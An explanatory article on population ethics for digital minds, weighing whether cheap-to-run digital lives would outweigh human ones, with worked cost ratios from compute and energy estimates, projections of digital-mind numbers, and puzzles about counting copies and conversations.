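# Population ethics for digital minds: what follows if they cost far less to support than humans

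## Why cheap digital minds raise a question in population ethics

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many individuals will ever exist, who they will be and how well they will live. Philosophers developed it to address human cases, such as whether a couple should have another child, how much to spend on limiting climate change and how many people a country should hold. A digital mind is a computer system that has, or is assumed to have, welfare of its own. If such minds are possible and need far less energy and material than humans do, the same resources could support many more lives. How to weigh the number of lives against their quality would then be a practical question about how to use resources.

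### Digital minds and their welfare

The term "digital minds" usually covers both simulations of a human brain and AI systems built by machine learning. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters. On the whole, respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely candidates for subjective experience in principle, but expected machine-learning systems to have it first.

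Authors define digital minds differently. Caviola and Saad count only computer systems with a capacity for subjective experience, and Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, in *Digital Minds*, likewise require that there be something it is like to be the system. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses a wider definition, which could include a system with strong desires and few or no conscious experiences. Welfare is the feature that matters for population ethics, because its theories add up welfare. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare requires consciousness. On a standard view, which Mogensen and colleagues associate with Peter Singer, only a being that can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences has welfare, but Shelly Kagan thinks that certain kinds of agency without consciousness might be enough.

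Welfare means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Some philosophers measure it by the balance of pleasure over pain, others by how far a person's desires are satisfied, and others by a list of goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. On any of these measures, population ethics needs a zero point, called the neutral level, at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. A life above this level is worth living, and a life below it is worse than nothing. If a choice only makes existing people better or worse off, it is enough to know how much their welfare changes, but the welfare of an added person can only be counted from a zero point.

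### What population ethics compares

An axiology is a theory that ranks outcomes, here whole populations, as better or worse. Write w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ for the lifetime welfare of each of the n individuals in a population. The total view ranks populations by the sum:

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

The average view ranks them by that sum divided by the number of individuals:

(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

The total and average views can rank two populations differently only when the populations differ in size, since at equal sizes both totals are divided by the same number. The introductory article *Population Ethics* compares a world of 100 people at welfare 10 with a world of 200 people at welfare 5. Each has a total of 1,000, so the total view ranks them equally, while the average view ranks the smaller world higher because its average is 10 rather than 5.

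In the same example, the total view's ranking depends heavily on setting the neutral level correctly. If the zero was set 2 points too low, the corrected welfare levels are 8 and 3 and the totals are 800 and 600, so the total view ranks the smaller world higher instead of ranking the two equally. The average view's ranking does not change.

In the average view, n has to count everyone who ever lives. Parfit (1984) points out in *Reasons and Persons* that a version that counted only the people alive after a choice would absurdly favor killing all but the most ecstatic. This point is relevant to digital minds, which an operator could delete and replace at will.

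### The utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", creatures that gain vastly more welfare from each sacrifice people make for them than those people lose. Under utilitarianism, people should maximize total welfare, which seems to require everyone else to give a utility monster all they have. Nozick thought this was an embarrassment for the theory.

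Parfit doubted that anyone can imagine a utility monster. If several billion people lived on starvation rations while one being consumed everything else, a small part of that being's share would relieve a vast amount of misery. This distribution could therefore produce the most total well-being only if the monster's life were millions of times as good as that of anyone we know. Parfit called the case a deep impossibility because it would require a major change in the laws of nature, and he thought this weakened the example as a test without making it worthless.

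Parfit then reached the same result in another way, by imagining an enormous population in which every life is only just worth living. If the population is large enough, its total happiness exceeds that of a smaller population of excellent lives. We can picture it by imagining one life barely worth living, and then a great many more. Parfit called this population "another Utility Monster". He conceded that nobody could produce it from a finite stock of resources, but he regarded that obstacle as merely technical, since a few assumptions about the nature and availability of resources would remove it. A steep fall in the cost of supporting a life is one such assumption, though no finite fall makes room for populations of unlimited size.

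In *The Monstrous Conclusion*, Stroppa finds Parfit's contrast between the two monsters unconvincing. He argues that people cannot really imagine the vast population either, and that in both cases it is enough to grasp that no quantity would make up for what is missing. He also separates two comparisons that are easy to confuse in talk of a "monster". Nozick holds the population fixed, and the people in it suffer so that the monster may gain. One can instead compare two different populations, say billions of very happy people and the monster alone, so that nobody suffers a loss. If the monster is happy enough, its population is then better on both the total and average views, because it has the larger sum and the higher average. The two views disagree about Parfit's vast population, which has a higher sum but a lower average. We should expect the same pattern from digital minds that are cheap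 to support but individually less well off than humans.

### Super-beneficiaries

Parfit quotes a passage from Mackay's *The Technology of Happiness* that reads like a plan for digital minds. Mackay argued that just as an engineer chooses the boiler that gets the most steam from coal, justice will mean choosing the sentient beings that get the most happiness from resources. Parfit remarked that one could call this a grotesque distortion of morality's concern with well-being.

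In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2021) use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They prefer it to "utility monster", which they consider a pejorative name for beings who might lead wonderful lives. They distinguish super-beneficiaries from beings with higher moral status than humans, whose interests would count for more even if those interests were no stronger than a human's.

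Shulman and Bostrom list nine routes by which digital minds might become super-beneficiaries:

- fast and exact copying
- a low cost of living
- faster thought, which packs more experienced time into a calendar year
- a better balance of pleasure over pain
- pleasures more intense than a human brain can produce
- desires that are trivially easy to satisfy
- desires of superhuman strength
- more of the goods on an objective list, such as friendship or achievement
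- a size of mind that yields more welfare for its cost

Several of these would make a digital life better than any human one. A low cost of living need not. A digital mind with exactly a human's welfare, at a hundredth of the cost, is a super-beneficiary in Shulman and Bostrom's sense and yet nothing like Nozick's monster. (Usage varies here too: Caviola and Saad reserve the word for digital minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare.)

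Including copying on the list has drawn a fair objection. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique written for the research group Arb Research, points out that a huge number of digital minds would show that most welfare was digital, but not that digital minds turn resources into welfare more efficiently than humans do. An argument from cheapness therefore has to rest on the cost of each life, not on the size of the population, which depends on the budget as well as that cost.

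### The argument in five premises

Put as a series of steps, the argument runs:

1. Digital minds can have welfare.
2. They cost far less to support than humans do.
3. Their welfare counts equally with the same amount of human welfare.
4. More good lives make an outcome better.
5. We should bring about the better outcome.

Therefore, resources should go to digital minds.

Shulman and Bostrom do not endorse this conclusion and look for a compromise instead. They observe that under a simple utilitarianism, assuming perfect compliance, humans would hand over everything to existing super-beneficiaries and die once they were no longer useful. Each of the premises also has critics.

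Against premise 1, Mogensen and colleagues cite Peter Godfrey-Smith and Anil Seth for views on which only biological systems have the organization that consciousness requires. They also cite John Searle for the view that conventional computers lack it. If welfare requires consciousness, these views rule out digital welfare. By contrast, participants in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a median probability of 90% that digital minds are possible in principle, but the survey probably overrepresented people who already took the idea seriously.

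Critics tend to doubt Premise 2, on cost, rather than reject it outright. According to the critique for Arb Research, Shulman and Bostrom call the premise plausible but offer little argument and no source for it.

Kagan denies that premise 3 holds in general. He would weight each interest by the moral status of the being that has it, so the same amount of welfare could count for less or more in a digital mind than in a human.

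Jan Narveson denies premise 4 because he thinks morality favors making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. Premise 4 is also false on the average view whenever the added lives, however good, fall below the existing average.

Nozick rejects premise 5 because he held that individuals have rights nobody may violate. *Absolutist AI* (2023) also rejects it. The paper supposes that the resources for one hundred happy humans could instead create a million super-beneficiaries, each ten times happier than the humans. It argues that an agent could accept that some such population would be more valuable and still have a duty not to replace the humans.

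The conclusion also requires a stronger version of premise 4, which says only that extra good lives are an improvement if nothing else changes. On a fixed budget, every digital mind uses resources that could have gone to a human, so the premise must also specify how to weigh the lives gained against the lives forgone. The total view weighs them by welfare, counting each unit equally. Someone could accept that good lives add value and still reject this weighting.

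Rejecting premise 5 does not solve the whole problem either. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if nobody violates anyone's rights, digital minds that already exist might have stronger claims than humans to public aid or scarce natural resources. They therefore ask separately whether to create super-beneficiaries and how to treat those that already exist. The first question requires comparing different possible populations. The second is closer to Nozick's original case, because humans and digital minds would both already exist and compete for the same things.

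### A worked example: 120 to 1

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, or 120 mind-months. The cost ratio, meaning the resources that support one human for a period divided by those that support one digital mind for the same period, is then 120. Shulman and Bostrom present the case as a hypothetical and give no calculation behind it, so the number is only illustrative, and a realistic figure could be much higher or lower.

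In this example, a fixed budget can support 1,000 humans for complete lives, 120,000 digital minds for lives of equal length, or a mixture, with 120 more digital minds for each human fewer. Every human life has welfare 50, each digital life has welfare w, and the neutral level is 0.

| Population | Individuals | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 1,000 | 50,000 | 50 |
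| One human fewer | 999 humans, 120 digital minds | 49,950 + 120w | (49,950 + 120w) / 1,119 |
| Digital minds only | 120,000 | 120,000w | w |

The example simplifies by counting energy as the only cost of a life, making digital minds free to create, and comparing populations before any of their members exist, so that nobody loses anything they already had. The fixed budget is probably its least realistic feature, since Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to increase the world's wealth by many orders of magnitude. But fixing the budget makes the conflict over resources easy to see.

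Nobody knows the value of w. Caviola and Saad's participants did not agree on whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive, neutral or negative on balance, though they leaned slightly toward positive. Some expected designers to build minds that flourish, while others pointed to neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training. At w = 50, the budget buys 120 digital lives as good as a human's for each human life. At w = 1, it buys lives barely worth living, and at w = −1, the same low cost means it buys 120,000 lives that are bad for those who live them.

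## What a digital life would cost, and how many there might be

The cost ratio of 120 in the worked example came from a hypothetical. A realistic ratio depends on how much computation a humanlike mind takes, how much energy a computer uses for that computation, and how much energy a human uses. Plausible estimates of the computation differ by a factor of 10,000. Estimates of a human's energy use differ by a factor of more than 100, depending on whether we count only the brain or everything a person consumes.

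### How much computation a humanlike mind needs

Researchers usually measure computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Each operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how many FLOP/s a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a human brain does. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods.

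Carlsmith gave most weight to estimates of how much computation it would take to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to reproduce what the brain can do. The simplest version multiplies the number of signals crossing the brain's synapses each second, an estimated 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, by the number of operations needed to model each signal, an estimated 1 to 100. This gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith found plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and he put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%.

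Carlsmith trusted the other methods less. One takes a part of the nervous system that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. Some neural-network models of retinal neurons pointed to higher estimates, but he treated them as weak evidence because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. Physics also limits how much computing the brain can be doing, because the brain runs on a small, known amount of power and erasing information always takes some energy.

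All these figures estimate the computation needed to match the brain's performance, and a mind might need more or less than that to have welfare. It would need more if welfare depends on biological detail that makes no difference to what the brain can do. Derek Shiller of the research group Rethink Priorities suggests in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that it might need less. The cerebellum holds a large share of the brain's neurons but contributes little to mental life, and people born with a single cerebral hemisphere can function normally. Matching only the parts of the brain that matter for having a mind might therefore take just 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

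Shiller also doubts that brain activity translates neatly into FLOP/s, because neurons are noisy and their behavior can depend on exact timing and on their chemical surroundings. He still uses Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a whole brain, so he doesn't provide independent support for it. Carlsmith warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question and that the experts he reached may have leaned toward low figures. He also assumed that a computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough, although these are often the bottleneck in practice.

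### The cost ratio on current hardware

Shiller lists the specifications of Nvidia's B200, a recent chip for AI work. At its peak it performs 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers while drawing 1,000 watts, which is 4.5 × 10¹² operations per joule. Reaching that peak requires skipping some of the zeros in the data, and the rate falls by half otherwise. Real programs also leave part of a chip idle, and cooling and other equipment draw power too, so a round 10¹² operations per joule is a more realistic figure. At that efficiency, a mind that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would draw 1,000 watts.

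A human brain runs on about 20 watts. The whole body uses about 100 watts, which is what 2,000 kilocalories of food a day supply. A person also uses energy for housing, transport, heating, and everything that farms and factories produce. The world consumes roughly 600 exajoules of primary energy a year, meaning energy in fuels and other sources before conversion to electricity. That is about 2,300 watts for each of the world's 8.2 billion people.

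For a mind that runs at human speed, these figures give the following cost ratios:

| Computation needed | Digital mind's power | Ratio, human brain only (20 W) | Ratio, whole body (100 W) | Ratio, share of primary energy (2,300 W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10 W | 2 | 10 | 230 |
| Central: 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1,000 W | 0.02 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| High: 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100,000 W | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.023 |

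The ratio reaches 120 in only one of the nine cells, which combines the lowest estimate of computation with the broadest measure of human energy use. In five cells the ratio is below 1, which means that the human uses less energy. These are the three cells on the high estimate and the two on the central estimate that count only the brain or only the body. When the human is counted as using a full share of primary energy, a digital mind on the central estimate uses less, but only by a factor of 2.3.

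The pattern depends little on the working figure for the chip. Using the B200's peak instead multiplies every ratio by 4.5, but no cell crosses 1 or 120. The same is true with 8-bit numbers, which double the peak rate again. With 4-bit numbers, two cells do cross, both in the whole-body column. The low estimate rises above 120 and the central estimate rises above 1. Nobody knows whether such coarse arithmetic could support a humanlike mind.

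The last column is probably the most relevant to a choice about how to spend a fixed stock of resources, since people need more than food. Shulman and Bostrom similarly say that housing and transport tend to cost more than the virtual goods that would meet a digital mind's equivalent needs. But this column overstates the digital mind's advantage in one respect, because it compares a human's primary energy with a computer's electricity. A power station that turns 40% of its fuel into electricity burns 25 watts of fuel to run a 10-watt mind. With that correction, the ratio of 230 falls to 92, and no cell in the table reaches 120.

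A digital mind also needs hardware as well as electricity. On the central estimate, a year's electricity for one mind costs about $1,750 at the 20 cents per kilowatt-hour that Shiller uses. In 2020 Carlsmith priced a chip with 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at about $10,000, so the ten chips needed for one mind would have cost about $100,000. If performance per dollar has improved by 30% a year since, as Shiller reports, the same capacity now costs about $21,000. Spread over a working life of five to eight years, the hardware costs between $2,600 and $4,100 a year, or more if the chips don't always run at their peak. Electricity and hardware together would cost less than most people in rich countries live on, but more than many of the world's poorest people live on.

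### How far the ratio could rise

The table describes the mid-2020s, but the argument that digital minds would cost far less to support than humans is about the future. Shiller estimates that chips' energy efficiency improves by around 40% a year. A human body's food needs stay about the same, so the ratio of human to digital energy use rises almost in proportion to chip efficiency. If the 40% trend continued, a digital mind on the central estimate would use as much energy as a human body in about 7 years. The ratio would reach 120 in about 12 years measured against a person's share of primary energy, and in about 21 years measured against the body's energy use.

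The human brain supports a mind on 20 watts, so such efficiency is physically possible. One participant in Caviola and Saad's survey proposed brain-level efficiency as a starting assumption for digital minds, and expected them to become more efficient over time. If a computer could match the brain, a digital mind would use about 1/115 of a person's share of the world's primary energy. Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 120 is therefore roughly what we would get by matching the brain's efficiency and eliminating the other energy uses of a human life.

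Landauer's principle sets a physical limit on how much further efficiency can improve. It gives a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020) discusses the principle in relation to the brain. At 10¹² operations per joule, a present-day chip uses enough energy on each operation to erase some 350 million bits. A floating-point operation consists of many simpler logical steps, so it must erase more than one bit, but far fewer than 350 million. If it erased 1,000, efficiency could improve about 350,000-fold before reaching the limit, which would take 38 years at 40% growth a year.

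An improvement of that size would raise every ratio in the table to more than 120 except the one for the high estimate of computation measured against the brain alone, which would be about 70. Engineers may run out of practical ways to save energy long before they reach the limit. There might also be ways around the limit, since the principle applies only to erasing information and some proposed computer designs avoid this. Premise 2 of the argument is therefore doubtful for present hardware, but a few decades of ordinary progress could make it true.

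### The cost of the first copy

The calculation so far covers only the cost of running a mind that already exists as software. Someone first has to train an AI system or scan a brain, which could be very expensive. Carlsmith gives the example of a program that classifies an image with about 10¹⁰ operations but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

If the first copy costs F and people eventually run N lives from it, each life costs F / N on top of its running cost. Suppose training takes 10²⁶ operations. A mind at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 3 × 10²² operations in a year, so training takes as much computation as running one such mind for 3,200 years, or 40 lives of 80 years. Training therefore doubles the cost of each life if only 40 lives follow, but adds just 0.004% if a million do. The running cost is a good estimate of the full cost per life only when many lives share the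 same training.

This arithmetic assumes that all the lives are copied from one template. Creating a million different digital individuals might mean paying for a million scans or for long periods of separate development. Scanning technology also remains a serious obstacle to brain simulation. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey cited it as one reason not to expect such simulations soon, and one participant pointed to large brain-simulation projects that had missed their goals.

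If digital minds are built by machine learning, the high cost of training might even cause their numbers to jump suddenly. Some participants reasoned that whoever can afford to train the first digital mind will own enough computers to run thousands or millions of copies at once. The owner could switch those computers from training the mind to running the copies.

### How many minds the available energy could support

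In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom estimated how many lives a civilization could support if it settled the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed that the supercluster has 10¹³ stars and that an average star could support 10¹⁰ biological humans, for a total of 10²³. He also assumed that advanced technology could use each star's energy to perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer. If each simulated mind needed 10¹⁷ operations per second, a star could support 10²⁵ of them, and the supercluster 10³⁸.

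Bostrom used these numbers to estimate that, if lives last a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes about 10³⁸ digital lives. That is roughly 10²⁹ a second, compared with 10¹⁴ a second if the settlers are biological. The estimate assumes that computer simulations can have experiences, that simulating their surroundings takes little extra computing power, and that a civilization can use the full output of every star, so it is best read as an upper bound on population.

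Bostrom's comparison of 10²⁵ digital minds with 10¹⁰ biological humans is weak evidence of how little energy a digital life would need. The digital population is so large because its computers capture all the energy of a star, while the biological humans would leave nearly all of it unused. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so 10²⁵ minds around a similar star would have 38 watts each, nearly twice what a human brain uses. The digital population is 10¹⁵ times the biological one, but each digital mind would use only about 60 times less energy than a person with a present-day share of the world's energy.

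Shiller calculates that 1% of the world's electricity could power about 10²³ FLOP/s with current chips, ignoring extra power for things like cooling. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per mind, that would run 100 million minds.

### How many people would want to build

Whether anyone would build that many is a separate matter, and it is the main subject of Shiller's report. He avoids deciding which systems are conscious or have welfare. Instead he counts systems by five outward traits:

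- goals or desires that stay consistent over time
- a stable and distinctive personality
- an ability to act in a complex environment, real or virtual
- a capacity to learn and change
- general intelligence or flexibility

A system can qualify without having all five traits. Shiller also rates each trait from 1 to 3 and squares the total to get a degree of "mindedness", because he thinks the traits matter more in combination. A system with a total of 10 thus counts about twice as much as one with a total of 7. His digital minds are therefore only candidates for moral concern. Some might have no welfare at all, so his projections are not estimates of the number of digital minds in the argument's sense.

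Shiller projects the number of digital minds in two ways. To estimate demand, he lists possible uses, such as virtual friends, tutors, employees, researchers, robot pets and characters in simulated worlds. For each use, he guesses when a workable product will appear, how many customers it could have and how many of them will adopt it, then adds up the results. To estimate supply, he projects the total computing power of the world's AI chips, assumes some fraction of it goes to digital minds, and divides that fraction by the computation one mind needs.

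The table gives Shiller's projections for demand and his "moderate" scenario for supply, in which 0.01% of the world's AI computing power goes to digital minds. He calculates supply for minds of several sizes. The small-model column is based on Llama-2 7B, a compact language model from 2023 that he estimates uses 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s. The brain-sized column is based on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per mind.

| Year | Demand, median | Demand, mean | Supply, small-model minds | Supply, brain-sized minds |
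|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 44 million | 62,000 |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 532 million | 745,000 |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 1.7 billion | 2.3 million |
| 2045 | 874 million | 8.0 billion | 2.2 billion | 3.1 million |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12.1 billion | 2.3 billion | 3.3 million |

The means are far above the medians because of unlikely scenarios with vast numbers of minds, mostly AI workers and simulated people. If every use reached the top of its 95% range at once, demand in 2050 would come to 91 billion.

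Shiller concludes that demand, rather than computing power, will probably limit the number of digital minds. People want only so many virtual friends or therapists, however cheap they become, and some will dislike the idea of a humanlike machine. Companies may also be able to automate work without building anything like a mind. Research is an exception because it could use almost unlimited numbers of AI workers. But Shiller observes that the systems with the most economic potential may also be the least plausible candidates for minds, since nobody needs a research tool to have a personality or desires of its own.

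The conclusion about computing power depends heavily on how large a mind has to be. There are enough small-model minds to meet median demand in every year of the table. With brain-sized minds, supply in 2050 falls short by a factor of about 400, and meeting demand would take 4% of the world's AI computing power instead of 0.01%. The shortfall shrinks if most digital minds are switched off most of the time. Shiller expects a virtual friend to run for about 6 hours a week. If every digital mind ran for that long, with the hours spread evenly through the week, about 48 million would be running at any moment, and 0.15% of the computing power would be enough. Shiller adds that a shortage would encourage companies to build more chips.

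Each of these adjustments also changes the value of the population. At the working figure for current chips, a mind the size of Llama-2 7B would draw 1.4 watts, so one person's share of primary energy would support about 1,600 of them. Assigning each of them a human's welfare would be a mistake, because the low energy use comes from assuming a much smaller system, which might have less welfare or none. Switching minds off has a similar effect. The 1.3 billion digital minds of 2050, at 6 hours a week each, would run for no more hours in total than 48 million running continuously.

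In Shiller's projections, customers pay for digital minds because they are useful, so a fall in cost adds to the population only when somebody wants another mind at the lower price. The fixed-budget example ignored demand, because it assumed that every unit of energy went to supporting somebody. A few of Caviola and Saad's participants thought that some people would instead create minds simply because those minds would have good lives, and mentioned utilitarians who want to increase total welfare.

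### What experts expected in 2025

Caviola and Saad asked their 67 participants how quickly digital minds would multiply once the first one existed. The participants, who answered in February and March 2025, included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Caviola and Saad told them to count only digital minds whose capacity for welfare was at least roughly that of a typical human. For this question, they also had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system and would arrive by 2040. The participants' median probability that any digital mind would exist by then was 40%.

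On those assumptions, the median participant expected the combined welfare capacity of digital minds to match that of 1,000 humans after one year, a million after two years, a billion after five years and a trillion after ten. Some expected much slower growth, so the mean time to match a billion humans was 89 years, even leaving out those who answered "never". One participant pointed out that assuming someone creates a digital mind by 2040 favors fast growth, because digital minds would then probably be fairly easy to make, and whatever led to the first would lead to more.

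We can compare these answers with Shiller's projections of computing power. A billion minds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would need 10²⁴ FLOP/s, about 4% of the world's AI computing power in 2040 in his moderate scenario, though he expects digital minds to receive far less than that. A trillion minds would need 10²⁷ FLOP/s, which is more than the world's total in his moderate scenario even in 2050, and about a third of the total in his most optimistic one. One survey participant suggested that better algorithms would close such gaps by letting the same hardware do more. But an algorithm might get the same performance from less computation by leaving out whatever gives a mind its welfare.

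The sample probably tilts toward people who take digital minds seriously, because Caviola and Saad recruited participants through digital-minds research groups, academic networks and AI policy organizations. Differences within the sample suggest that the tilt affects the estimates. The researchers on digital minds gave a median probability of 50.5% that digital minds will exist by 2040, while the seven professional forecasters gave 15%. However, Caviola and Saad report that a larger survey of AI researchers and the American public found a median date of 2050 for an even chance of AI with subjective experience. Their own participants also gave even odds by 2050.

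Most participants did not expect much digital welfare to come from super-beneficiaries, meaning minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The median estimate was that they would account for 7.5% of all digital welfare ten years after the first digital mind, and the most common answer was zero. Some participants saw no commercial reason to build such minds, and others suspected that welfare capacity grows more slowly than computing power. A few questioned whether "1,000 times a human's capacity" means anything. Others replied that even a handful of super-beneficiaries could account for most of the total. If the majority is right, digital minds will matter mainly because there are many of them, so the cost of supporting an ordinary one is more important to the argument than whether super-beneficiaries are possible.

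These forecasts concern how much welfare digital minds could have, and minds with a large capacity for welfare could also suffer greatly. Participants leaned slightly toward expecting positive net welfare after ten years, with a median of 5 and a mean of 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. About 20% expected net welfare to be negative. Optimists argued that happier digital minds might work better and sell better, and that digital minds might be able to alter themselves to avoid bad experiences. Pessimists expected monotonous work, little control over their own lives and no legal protection.

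Participants were more favorable toward a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040, if one could be enforced. On a scale where 7 meant definitely good, the median answer was 5 and the most common was 6. Of the 65 participants, 8 thought a moratorium would be bad. Supporters wanted time to prepare, and some also worried that a rapidly growing digital population would compete with humans for energy and space until neither had enough. Opponents feared that a temporary ban might become permanent, which would be a great loss if digital lives would be good.

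Opponents also warned that computing power would keep accumulating during the pause, so digital minds might arrive suddenly and in much larger numbers when it ended. If energy efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, a digital mind in 2040 would need about 1/110 as much energy as the same mind in 2026.

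## What counts as one mind, and how much each counts

A cost per mind means little until we know what counts as one mind. Humans are easy to count because each has one body and one brain, and human brains are similar in size and speed. But an operator can run many copies of the same program, use one program for thousands of conversations, change its speed, or build it at almost any size. These choices can change how many minds a budget buys, or the welfare of each, by far more than the factor of 120 in the worked example.

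### Identical copies

The cheapest way to fill a computer with digital minds is probably to run many copies of the same one, because only the first needs a scan or training. Kent's *Replication Ethics* (2019) adds that engineers would have to optimize the software only once. The 120,000 digital minds in the worked example could therefore all be living the same life. Their total welfare is 120,000 times that of one mind only if identical runs produce separate experiences and repeating an experience adds value.

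Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, defends Duplication, the view that identical runs of a mind produce separate experiences. The opposing view, Unification, holds that two brains in exactly the same state share a single experience. Bostrom argues that Unification has unacceptable consequences. If it were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so there would be no hedonistic objection to making the copy.

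The problem gets worse if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks likely. Random processes would then have produced every possible human brain state somewhere, so under Unification nobody could cause any new pain or pleasure. Your brain might also stop producing experiences tonight because it had entered a state that a brain in a distant galaxy had already been in. Arnold Zuboff, the only explicit defender of Unification that Bostrom could find, imagined gradually swapping the parts of two identical brains. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about which person is which, and that there are two experiences throughout.

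Even if Duplication is true, repeated experiences might add less value than new ones. Kent imagines a group of terminally ill 21-year-olds whose brains we can scan just before they die. We can run one good simulated life for each of N people, or run the life of one of them, Alice, N times. The runs are isolated from one another and from the outside world, and every run of Alice's life is identical. Kent sees no reason to care whether the runs happen at once or one after another, but he finds it harder to say whether N Alices are as good as N different people.

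One answer is that each life has the same value V, so N runs of Alice's life and the lives of N different people have the same total value, NV. Another, which Kent calls replication inferiority, is that repeats of Alice's life are worth less than lives of different people. The most extreme answer, replication futility, is that repeats are worth nothing once her life has happened. Kent finds replication inferiority appealing but not easy to justify. We value an eleventh orange less than the first because we get tired of oranges, but nobody can get tired of Alice's life in this way, because no run of her remembers the others and nobody outside meets any of them. Kent also suggests that it would be unfair to give Alice N lives and the others none. This unfairness is a reason to prefer N different people, but it doesn't show that the repeats are worth less.

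The answers give very different values for 120,000 identical lives, each at welfare 50. The same budget could instead support 1,000 humans with a total welfare of 50,000.

| How repeats count | Value of 120,000 identical lives |
|---|---|
| Every run counts in full | 6,000,000 |
| Each repeat adds 1% as much as the first run | 60,050 |
| Each repeat adds 99% as much as the run before it | 5,000 |
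| Only the first run counts | 50 |

Both middle rows are versions of replication inferiority, but the digital population outweighs the humans in only one of them. So besides knowing that repeats are worth less, we need to know whether their value levels off or keeps shrinking toward zero.

The result also depends on how much the digital lives differ. Even under replication futility, 1,000 different digital lives, each repeated 120 times, would match the humans. Copies made from the same scan also stop being identical once their surroundings differ, as they would if the copies did different jobs.

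Kent argues that small differences shouldn't matter much, though. Suppose two runs of Alice's life differ only in the shade of one point in her visual field for a moment. If an exact repeat adds no value, the second run must add almost none. Otherwise, an AI system told to maximize the number of different lives could run whichever life was cheapest over and over, with tiny changes each time.

To rule this out, we would need a measure of the distance between any two lives, and a rule that limits the combined value of lives that are close together. Kent doesn't claim to know what the measure should be. He notes that if the space of possible lives is compact (roughly, bounded and without gaps), then any large enough population must contain two lives as close together as we like. The rule could then apply to humans as well. Kent warns that people could use such arguments to dehumanize groups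 they dislike, and he suggests treating any two present-day human lives as infinitely far apart.

Bostrom's objections to Unification also count against replication futility. Replication futility implies that running a miserable life 120,000 times is no worse than running it once. Someone could say that repeated suffering counts in full while repeated happiness does not, but they would have to explain the difference. Replication futility also implies that creating a good life never adds value in an infinite universe where every possible life has already happened. This last objection isn't decisive, because simple addition has a similar problem. If the universe already contains infinite welfare, one more life doesn't increase the total.

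Kent finds some support for futility in Parfit's discussion of a machine that destroys a person and builds two replicas. Parfit thought this would be about as good for the person as ordinary survival, even though the replicas would together have twice as many years of life ahead. But Parfit was asking what would be good for the original person, not whether two lives make a better outcome than one.

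### Fractions of a mind

Counting runs can itself be difficult. Kent observes that we could think of each wire in a computer as two thinner wires side by side, and so describe one computer as two. Bostrom argues that imagining this division changes nothing, but insulating the two halves of every wire from each other creates two computers, because each can then respond to its own inputs whatever happens in the other. On this account, thicker wires alone do not create extra minds.

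Bostrom then considers insulation that works only some of the time, so that the halves are partly independent. He thinks any exact point at which one mind becomes two would be arbitrary, and suggests there could be a fractional number of minds in between.

The same issue arises with a single unreliable computer. Suppose each of its basic components gives the right output with a probability of 99%, and by luck they all do so throughout one run. As the components become less reliable, such a run gradually turns from a computation into a coincidence that looks like one. Bostrom suggests that the amount of experience shrinks too, perhaps to 0.85 of a mind, even though the experience would feel the same. At that rate, 120,000 such minds would contain as much experience as 102,000 full ones. Real computers are reliable enough that this probably makes little difference, but it could matter if engineers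 saved energy by making components that behave more randomly.

### The model, the running process or the conversation

Today's AI companies seldom need to run exactly the same conversation twice. They train a model (essentially a large file of numbers), load it onto many machines, and use each machine for many conversations. The individual, if there is one, might be the model, the process running on a particular group of machines, or a single conversation.

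Whether a digital mind uses much more energy than a human or much less can depend on what counts as one mind. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* gives the example of one model on one cluster of chips that provides conversations for a hundred virtual friends. Suppose 1,000 such clusters run the model, each drawing 10,000 watts. If the model is the individual, there is one mind using 10 million watts. If each cluster's running process is an individual, there are 1,000 minds using 10,000 watts each. If each conversation is an individual, there are 100,000 minds using 100 watts each. One person's share of the world's primary energy, 2,300 watts, would therefore support about 0.0002, 0.23 or 23 digital minds, respectively.

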